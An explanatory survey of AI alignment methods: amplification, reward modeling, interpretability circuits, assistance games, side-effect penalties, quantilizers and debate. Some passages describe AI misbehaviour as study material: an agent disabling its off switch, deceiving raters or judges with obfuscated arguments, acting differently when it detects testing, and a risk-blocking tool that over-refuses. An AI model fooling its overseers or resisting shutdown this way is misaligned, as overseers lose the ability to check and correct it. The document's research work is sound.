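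At first the model's copies give nonsense answers, so the model can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once it has learned to answer easy questions, the person and the copies can together answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns to answer those. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an enormous team of people. The goal is implicit in how the person combines the copies' answers and is never written as a formula.

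One of their five experiments is like shuffling 64 cards repeatedly in the same way. To find where the card in position 5 ends up after 20 shuffles, the team first asks where it is after 10. If the answer is position 41, the team then asks where a card in position 41 ends up after 10 shuffles. A model that can answer questions about 10 shuffles can therefore help teach itself to answer questions about 20.

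The method solved all five tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

No person took part in these experiments. A hand-written program split up the problems, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results are no evidence of whether people can split up interesting real problems. They thought people could, mainly because organisations often outperform individuals. Unlike employees, the copies also have no office politics and needn't be efficient. The team only has to do slightly better than a single copy.

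### Helping people to judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to RLHF. The user first trains an assistant with ordinary human feedback on a task that people can judge. The assistant then helps the user judge the work of a second, more capable agent, which helps with a third. For example, training an agent to write a fantasy novel would require someone to read every draft. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and track character development, each of which is easier than writing a novel.

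Reward modeling assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for a bare yes or no, since checking the answer can take as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to come up with.

They also noticed that if the assistants overlook one aspect of the work, the new agent may push that aspect in any direction, a weakness that anticipates Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. They left open whether mistakes build up from one agent to the next. Suppose each assistant's answer is right 99 percent of the time, each judgement needs two such answers, and one mistake spoils the judgement. The next level is then right 98 percent of the time, the one after that 96 percent, and after six levels only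 53 percent. Accuracy would be much higher if the assistants caught one another's mistakes.

OpenAI tried both ideas on real tasks. In 2021 it trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, so raters didn't have to read the books. About 5 percent of the book summaries were as good as an average human summary. In 2022 it found that raters noticed about 50 percent more flaws in a summary when they could read a model's criticisms of it.

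CriticGPT, from 2024, is the closest match to a single step of recursive reward modelling. OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code and used RLHF to train a model to point them out. People who reviewed code with the model's help outperformed those without it 60 percent of the time, although the model also flagged bugs that didn't exist.

Developers use assistant models to evaluate outputs, but often without the person the assistants were supposed to help. In AI feedback, the model's judgment is used directly in training. Leike and colleagues expected the user's share of the work to shrink as trust in the assistants grew. It has shrunk largely because human ratings are expensive, and it isn't clear that the trust is justified.

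### Are reasoning models a form of amplification?

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have revived interest in the 2018 amplification scheme. A model that reasons for ten minutes usually does better than the same model answering at once. If developers train the next model on the results, it can give some of the same answers immediately and solve harder problems when it also reasons for ten minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord compared this process to amplification in a 2025 essay on longer reasoning. DeepSeek followed part of this cycle when it made R1. It used an intermediate model to write several hundred thousand reasoned solutions, kept the good ones, and trained its base model on them.

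R1's training mechanism is similar to the one Christiano and colleagues proposed, but the goal comes from a different source. R1 learned to reason largely from problems with checkable answers, while their scheme had no external score. They had named this as the main difference between their scheme and AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by searching ahead and training on the results. In this respect, a model trained on maths answers is much closer to AlphaZero.

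Amplification was supposed to make AI safer by applying a person's judgement at every step. Training on final answers rewards any chain of thought that ends correctly, whether or not a person would endorse the steps. A single chain of thought also does not divide a problem among independent copies of the model, each with a small question whose answer somebody could check.

Defenders can reply that the original scheme wouldn't have produced readable reasoning either. It discarded the team's intermediate steps after training, and the model could reach the answers in its own way.

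Some safety training is closer to amplification. In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about a request with the company's written policy in its prompt. A second model grades the results against the policy, and the first then trains on the best ones with the policy removed from the prompt. Constitutional AI's cycle of answering, criticising and rewriting has the same form. Neither method needs questions with checkable answers, and both use a written text where the 2018 scheme used a person. Amplification therefore survives as a way to make models more capable and better at following a policy. Its inventors mainly hoped it would let people oversee work far beyond their own abilities, and that has not been tested on the scale they had in mind.

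### What carried over from image networks

Olah's team tried to find out what happens inside a network without changing its training. In their 2020 introduction to circuits, they claimed that image networks contain features, which are units that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve; that weighted connections join these features into circuits people can read; and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In one example, a car detector responded to windows above and wheels below.

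In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, Wentworth conceded that the team had probably kept some hard-to-describe skills when it moved to language models. But he expected the team to have to start over again at the next change of architecture, and advised it to look for tools that work on both images and text.

He had good reason for this at the time. Olah had moved to Anthropic, and the team's first paper on language models there, in December 2021, covered tiny models that had at most two layers and lacked the ordinary neurons found in full-sized models. A catalogue of curve detectors was no use for text. Viewing connections as small images didn't help either, because that method relies on connections being laid out in space, as they are in an image network.

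The ideas in the 2020 work lasted better than its findings. That work found single neurons that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and suggested that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. This idea became the team's main explanation of why language models are hard to interpret. It also led to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity of many neurons as a few active features from a large dictionary. In 2023 the team used one to split 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to understand.

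In 2024, "Scaling Monosemanticity" extracted a dictionary of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge and responded to photographs of it, even though the dictionary had been built from text alone. That same year, Liv Gorton applied the same method to InceptionV1, the image network studied in 2020, and found curve detectors that the original researchers had missed. Wentworth had recommended this kind of tool.

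By 2025 the team was tracing circuits again. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The team lost most of its specific results and a year or two of work when it moved from images to text, but it kept its research programme. Wentworth's forecast about the next change remains unresolved, because the leading language models of 2026 still use the transformer, as those of 2022 did. Long reasoning is a smaller test of the same kind, because a traced circuit explains how a model chose one token, and a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers.

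Circuits research has done little to make products more useful, so the argument for it depends on whether it helps with alignment. In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and shifted to other work. Later that year, Anthropic found related methods useful when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Its researchers identified internal signals associated with the model recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

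## Which constructive proposals stayed in small environments?

Moving from image networks to language models set circuits research back a year or two. Researchers have mostly not applied assistance games, impact penalties and quantilizers to language models in their original form, although the inventors of these methods worked them out at least as carefully. A method can fail to spread because its premises don't fit the new systems, it costs too much, nobody can make money from it, or something simpler does the same job. The reason is different for each of these three.

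### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant. At each step both act, the state of the world changes, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a is the person's action, b is the assistant's action, and θ describes the person's goal. The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the person sees θ. The assistant can base its actions on everything it has observed so far, and the aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest average total reward. Alan Fern and colleagues published a similar model in 2014, two years before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

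Suppose a user asks for last quarter's sales figures. The assistant thinks she wants a one-page summary with probability 0.6 and a full spreadsheet with probability 0.4. The right document is worth 10 to her and the wrong one −5. Sending the summary at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 on average. If answering a question takes time she values at 1, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Watching her may show which document she wants without taking any of her time, for example if she has just opened a blank spreadsheet.

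The assistant also gains nothing by fooling the user, because its reward depends on what she wants, not on how satisfied she feels. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF encourages the opposite habits, because raters can be fooled and usually judge a single reply, which makes a clarifying question look worse than a confident answer.

The amount of computation is the obstacle, because the assistant has to plan for every goal the person might have and for what each action might reveal about that goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that in the best pair of policies, the person chooses actions partly to teach the assistant, and the assistant interprets them with that in mind. Researchers have found an exponentially faster way to compute such pairs, but it is still too slow to use while an assistant is running. The few earlier experiments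 therefore used small settings, such as grid worlds, with about ten possible goals or fewer.

### More than 10^400 possible houses

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a simulator of the video game Minecraft. The person and the assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house they are building. Both players gain a point for every correct placement or removal and lose one for every mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints, and the assistant can choose from over 20,000 actions.

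Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. It easily learned to build a house from a known blueprint, but it did poorly as an assistant. Most guesses about where a block belongs are wrong early in training, so the assistant learned to leave the blocks alone. Even after several adjustments, it built only about 7 percent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

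The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero with a neural network that estimates four things from the history of the game: which action is best, how much reward remains, which block belongs in each cell, and what the person will do next. A tree search tries possible sequences of actions, using the last two estimates to fill in what the assistant can't see. The network is then trained to match the search's choices, the true blueprint and the person's actual actions. Once trained, it performs just as well without the search.

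Training the assistant requires a simulated person, since nobody would play that many games. The researchers recorded 18 games by five people and compared eight models of how people build. Models that assumed nearly optimal play built houses much faster than people do and predicted people's actions poorly, and assistants trained with them did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with search. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that somebody must supply an assumption about how people pursue their goals, and here the choice of assumption measurably affected how well the assistants did.

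The team compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on the way companies train language models. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict what a builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The other had further training on recordings of an expert human helper. All three assistants worked with the same simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions the person needed | Share built by the assistant |
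|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the imitation-trained assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an experienced human player, in varying order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

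The comparison probably overstates AssistanceZero's advantage. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only about nine recorded games with a human helper, whereas OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for the same stage of training InstructGPT. The comparison also included no assistant trained with RLHF, because raters would have had to judge single moves, such as one step to the left.

### From blocks to messages

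Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for language models. Messages would replace the blocks, and a written task description would replace the blueprint. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

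Most of the parts needed to train an assistant this way already exist. For example, τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, uses a language model to play the customer. But τ²-bench only tests agents, and somebody still has to show that an assistant trained this way is better for real users. The judge is also a weak point because its verdict on a conversation is another proxy that the assistant can learn to exploit, whereas in Minecraft a program can compare the house with the blueprint exactly.

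Theoretical work from July 2026 helps with the computing problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an exact solution to the game for cases where a single step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who meet repeatedly and must learn to understand each other. In the long run, the person and assistant get at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Neither paper includes the missing experiment with a language model.

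Assistance games seem to have had low uptake mainly because they are expensive to build. RLHF needs only comparisons of answers, while an assistance game needs a range of possible goals, a simulated person and a planner that can handle both. Lack of demand is a less convincing reason, since most users would pay for an assistant that asks the right question at the right moment. Pretraining has removed part of the need for assistance games, because a language model can often guess what an ordinary request means, but it doesn't teach a model when to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained agents learned to ask when a task named an ambiguous contact. Assistance games still seem to need someone to fund a large trial.

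### Vases, boxes and sushi

A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way if its instructions don't mention the vase. Impact penalties are meant to prevent this without a list of everything the robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d from the reward at each step, where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets the strength of the penalty. The agent can still make changes its task requires, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, if the reward outweighs the penalty.

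Their measure is the average loss of reachability over all possible states x:

d = average of max(0, reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x from the current state)

In the simplest version, reachability is 1 if the agent can get to a state and 0 if it can't. In one small grid world, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck forever, and a slightly longer one pushes it aside. Suppose there are 20 possible arrangements of agent and box, all reachable from the baseline. If 8 remain reachable after the agent pushes the box into the corner, the penalty is 12/20 = 0.6. If 18 remain reachable after it pushes the box aside, the penalty is 0.1. With β = 1, the agent takes the short route only if that gives at least 0.5 more reward. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, would give both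 routes the same penalty, and would penalize breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure:

| Baseline | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Take a dish off a sushi conveyor belt, because a customer is about to eat it and that can't be undone |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, then put the vase back to be smashed |
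| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these, provided that the penalty includes delayed effects |

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the most reward of type i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The agent is then trained on:

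R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

The idea is that breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with many goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect with the box.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If the agent were about to be shut down, hiding would greatly increase what it could achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover this. But the basic version failed a test with an off switch. Suppose the only extra reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, each later step counts for 0.996 of the one before, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it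 at the next step. The penalty is tiny because these values differ by only 1. Turner and colleagues suggested comparing forecasts several steps ahead.

A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used the largest environment, SafeLife, a set of randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent needed only one random reward function to finish its task while avoiding many side effects.

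### Undoing what a tool has done

Both penalties require a program to calculate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and what the agent could still do afterwards. This is feasible in a gridworld. But when a language model writes a paragraph, the important effects are on the readers, and nobody can list the states a reader might be in. It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing when a user is waiting for an answer.

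Agents that run tools are a better fit, since files and databases do have states. But restoring the state may not undo the harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which names relative reachability as a precedent, points out that people who have read a public message still know what it said after the agent deletes it. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 that do more than read, 115 are in the least reversible class, which includes any tool that sends content to outsiders.

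In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed it, and a recovery procedure restored the original, erasing the other writer's work along with the agent's edit. The sushi problem recurred because the procedure compared the file with its starting state. The tools' classes also depend on judgement. A reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed with the original label for only 75 of 148 tools, partly because he made different assumptions about who might have seen the change.

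*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) automatically blocks tool calls that look too risky to undo. A person lists in advance which tools can reverse which others and at what cost. Before each call that would change something, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and refuses the call if the score is below 0.8. On τ²-bench, average task reward rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, it rose from 0.29 to 0.47 for a small Llama model but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for the best agent, Qwen3.5-27B. Task reward doesn't measure the harm prevented, so some of the refusals may have been right, but a company selling a capable agent would notice the lost sales before it noticed that benefit.

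*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) stays closest to the original formula. It replaces the Q-values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, and compares each proposed action with a cautious alternative. Suppose a large code change is worth 0.9 and the cautious alternative, a minimal fix, is worth 0.3. Three overseers rate their concern about the fix at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and about the large change at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The differences add up to 0.9, which is multiplied by λ and subtracted from the large change's value. With λ = 0.5, the large change scores 0.45 and the agent still chooses it. With λ = 1, it scores zero and the agent makes the minimal fix. The program raises λ after a bad outcome and lowers it after good ones, which provably keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. In tests on programming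 tasks and text-based games, the actual rates were close to the targets, but the agent did less useful work when the target was tighter.

Random goals worked in the grid worlds because the Q-values measured what the agent could still do. This version replaces that measurement with an overseer's score, which is only an opinion, so harm that no overseer notices carries no penalty. The guarantee also requires a safe alternative at every step and some way to find out afterwards whether harm occurred. Overman and Bayati say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

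The original side-effect penalties seem to have no future as a way to train language models. Their premises don't fit text, and learning a value function for every extra goal would take a lot of compute. Backups, restricted permissions and requests for approval are simpler. But preventing side effects has become more pressing now that agents can delete company data, and the people working on it have run into the same difficulties with baselines that Krakovna and colleagues found in 2018.

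### Picking at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard an agent pursues its goal without changing the goal. It uses a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trustworthy person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that could reduce cancer by causing another fatal illness. People would almost never choose that plan, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it either, even if it scored well.

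No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If hidden costs are never negative, the expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution, however badly the score reflects the real goal.

Suppose there are 1,000 plans for making money, with scores from 1 to 1,000, and people choose each plan equally often. The top plan would crash a market and cost $1 million, and the others are harmless.

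| How the agent chooses | Average score | Chance of a crash | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people do | 500.5 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| Best of 10 random plans | 910 | 1.0% | $10,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 1% | $10,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Highest score | 1,000 | 100% | $1,000,000 |

Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score by less than 5 percent but multiplies the expected cost by ten. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee can score higher if only the hidden cost's average under the base distribution is known.

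The guarantee covers only a single choice. An agent that quantilizes three decisions separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists other difficulties, such as where to get the trusted distribution and how to set q. Setting q is hard because lowering it seems to improve results until something suddenly goes wrong. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build other quantilizers.

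*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on two simple control tasks and a pinball game, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In all three, quantilizers beat agents that maximised the faulty score. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in one, a simulated hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory had predicted the best results in pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

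### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

Language-model developers use best-of-n sampling, which is very similar to quantilization. The chance that a given answer appears among n samples is at most n times its chance in one sample, so best-of-10 sampling, like a quantilizer with q = 0.1, can make an answer at most ten times as likely. Best-of-10 moves the model less on average, with a KL divergence from the base distribution of at most ln 10 − 9/10, or 1.4, compared with ln 10, or 2.3, for the quantilizer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula for best-of-n's divergence, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound.

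Raising n has the same drawback as lowering q. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the loss caused by a reward model's errors can grow with the square root of n, so four times as many samples can double it. The paper's method, designed for privacy, favors high-scoring samples less strongly, which keeps the exploitation of errors from growing without limit.

The KL penalty in RLHF also keeps a model near a base distribution, but it limits the average change in probability rather than the change for each answer. If one answer scores 10β higher than another, where β is the penalty's weight, the penalised optimum multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000. Rare answers with scores that are far too high, like those in Kwa and colleagues' example, can therefore become common. A quantilizer would prevent this. For agents that make many decisions, *Correlated Proxies* found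 that penalties on changes in the situations an agent reaches worked better than penalties on changes in its individual actions. The action penalties were hard to tune in some environments.

The KL penalty's resemblance to quantilization looks like independent discovery. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used the penalty in 2017 to keep a melody-writing network close to real music, and Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 to keep GPT-2's text natural. Neither purpose depended on Taylor's argument about hidden costs. Carey notes that Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch also rediscovered quantilization in robotics in 2017, as a way to plan with an imperfect model of the world.

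Assessments differ on how hard a true quantilizer would be to build today. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an online explainer, suggests sampling many answers from a pretrained model and picking at random from the best, but expects the results to be too poor to be useful. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who proposes risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer "an open problem". These views are compatible because sampling works for a short answer, but an agent that takes thousands of steps would need a base distribution over whole courses of action.

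Language models made the main premise of quantilizers more realistic, unlike those of the other two proposals. In 2015 nobody had a good model of what a person would do in an arbitrary situation. A pretrained model is a rough one, although it has also learned from fiction and from people nobody should imitate. Simpler methods that give most of the benefit have replaced quantilizers, and those methods are changing too. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert still presents the KL penalty as part of standard RLHF but says that best practice is different for training on checkable rewards. Developers may also train in several stages and measure drift only from the end of the previous stage. If each of three stages allows a tenfold increase in some harmful behaviour, together they allow a thousandfold increase. Taylor found the same problem with repeated decisions.

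## What happened when debate met its own negative result?

Unlike assistance games, impact penalties and quantilizers, which ran into practical obstacles, debate faced an argument against it that one of its inventors helped to make. Since 2020, researchers have developed the method and the objection together.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave more true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. The debate is needed only in training, so a user would normally see just the answer.

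Irving and colleagues based debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose two debaters are asked where a user should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge sees only one path through the huge tree of possible points and counterpoints, chosen by two opponents who each look for the other's weakest point. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because they have admitted that their first answer was wrong.

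### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

The theoretical support for debate came from complexity theory. In the argument, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI, Alice, proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can settle problems in the class NP, such as large sudokus. With an opposing AI, Bob, the question becomes whether Alice has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "Alice has a statement" and another "whatever Bob replies" to that question.

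If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. This is because every PSPACE problem can be restated as a question of this alternating form.

Counting primes shows how the debate works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says 26. She has to say how many are in each half, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob points to the upper half, which has only 10. Alice then splits that range, and they continue until they reach a single number, say 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge checks some additions and notices that 91 is 7 × 13. For numbers up to 2^1000, the debate takes only about 1,000 halvings.

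However, Bob has to know which half contains the lie, which requires knowing the true count. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can compute it. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random bright pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't misreport. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

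| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar can change its claim | Honest side wins, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column the liar got credit if any of the nine false digits would have fooled the judge, so a poor choice of lie doesn't explain the honest debater's advantage. Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater couldn't show the dark gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8.

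### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano then tried debate with people. In their experiments, described in *Debate update* (2020), contractors and researchers argued about physics problems in front of lay judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop each one. It introduced a fixed format of claims and objections after debaters dodged questions, and added cross-examination after they used words ambiguously and settled on a meaning later. In the AI version of cross-examination, the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, so the answers can't be adjusted to suit later arguments. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the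 debate stood in for the copy.

The team found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show, without finding the factors, that such a number isn't prime. If an odd number N is prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

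Suppose a dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. He argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X other than RSA-2048 itself. Asked to defend either claim, he splits the range again. After ten rounds of splitting every range, there are 1,024 claims, and at most two are false. His opponent knows that at least one is false, but if she could reliably tell which range contained a factor, she could keep narrowing the range until she had factored the number. A judge who checks ten of the claims at random has about a 2 percent chance of finding a false one.

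The honest debater also needs a long argument to prove that the quick test works. The dishonest debater can reply that that argument must contain a mistake somewhere, though he can't say where. If the judge samples steps from either argument, they will almost certainly look fine.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain why a mistake in her proof would be easier to find. But they could build obfuscated arguments without this weakness for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They also gave a general recipe, in which a debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but nobody knows which without knowing whether A is true. Splitting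 each assertion the same way for ten rounds gives 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

In their experiments, Barnes and Christiano had found a strategy that worked against their rules, and they could see no way to stop it, but they hadn't proved that no rules could. They credited Irving and others with raising the general worry years earlier. They added the finding that human debaters could often produce such arguments in ordinary language.

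The result greatly reduced what Barnes and Christiano hoped debate could do. They thought that if the debaters have limited computing power, people could trust debate's answers to problems in roughly the class MA, instead of PSPACE. For problems in MA, the debaters can write out the whole argument and a judge can check it with the help of random numbers. An expert often knows things she couldn't justify to a layperson this way, since her confidence comes partly from experience. Barnes and Christiano expected the same difficulty to affect iterated amplification, which also relies on splitting up questions.

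### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate for systems with limited computing power. Its simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice does the task and writes down every step.
2. Bob either accepts the result or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

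An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

Another version allows for people who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and predicts that 75 percent of raters would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent. The guarantee requires that small changes in such percentages have a limited effect on the final answer. If changing them by δ can change the probability of a "yes" by at most K × δ, the number of ratings needed grows with K². With the constants in the proof, even a K of 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, which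 is far from practical.

This kind of debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out factors, she would have to do so one at a time, which would take far too long. But the same rule would make an honest programmer document every detail of a large software change, including the answers to objections nobody has raised. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented the work at the 2024 ICML conference, they still listed obfuscated arguments as future work.

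The judge can decide after reading very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out a computation of about a million elementary operations and Bob points to a faulty one. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the operation and three more to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that logarithmically many bits are enough for everything that efficient debates can settle. But their theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't cover cases where Bob can't find the fault.

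### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In June 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol aimed directly at obfuscation. Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
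4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until the judge can decide it directly.

After each split, the scoring compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by those he gives its parts. In the last round, it compares his probability with the judge's verdict. Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the error and loses if she got the direction wrong. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who is eventually proved right more than recovers her earlier losses.

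Suppose Alice again claims that a number has no factors, and splits this into ten claims, each saying that a different range contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one range contains a factor but not which, so he gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so Bob has stopped her from profiting even though he hasn't found the factor.

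Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. If a valid proof has 50 steps, all of them necessary, Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. He has then rejected the conclusion completely, but he gives each step a 98 percent chance of being right, which is only two points too low. Alice can challenge only one step at a time, so she gains little by doing so.

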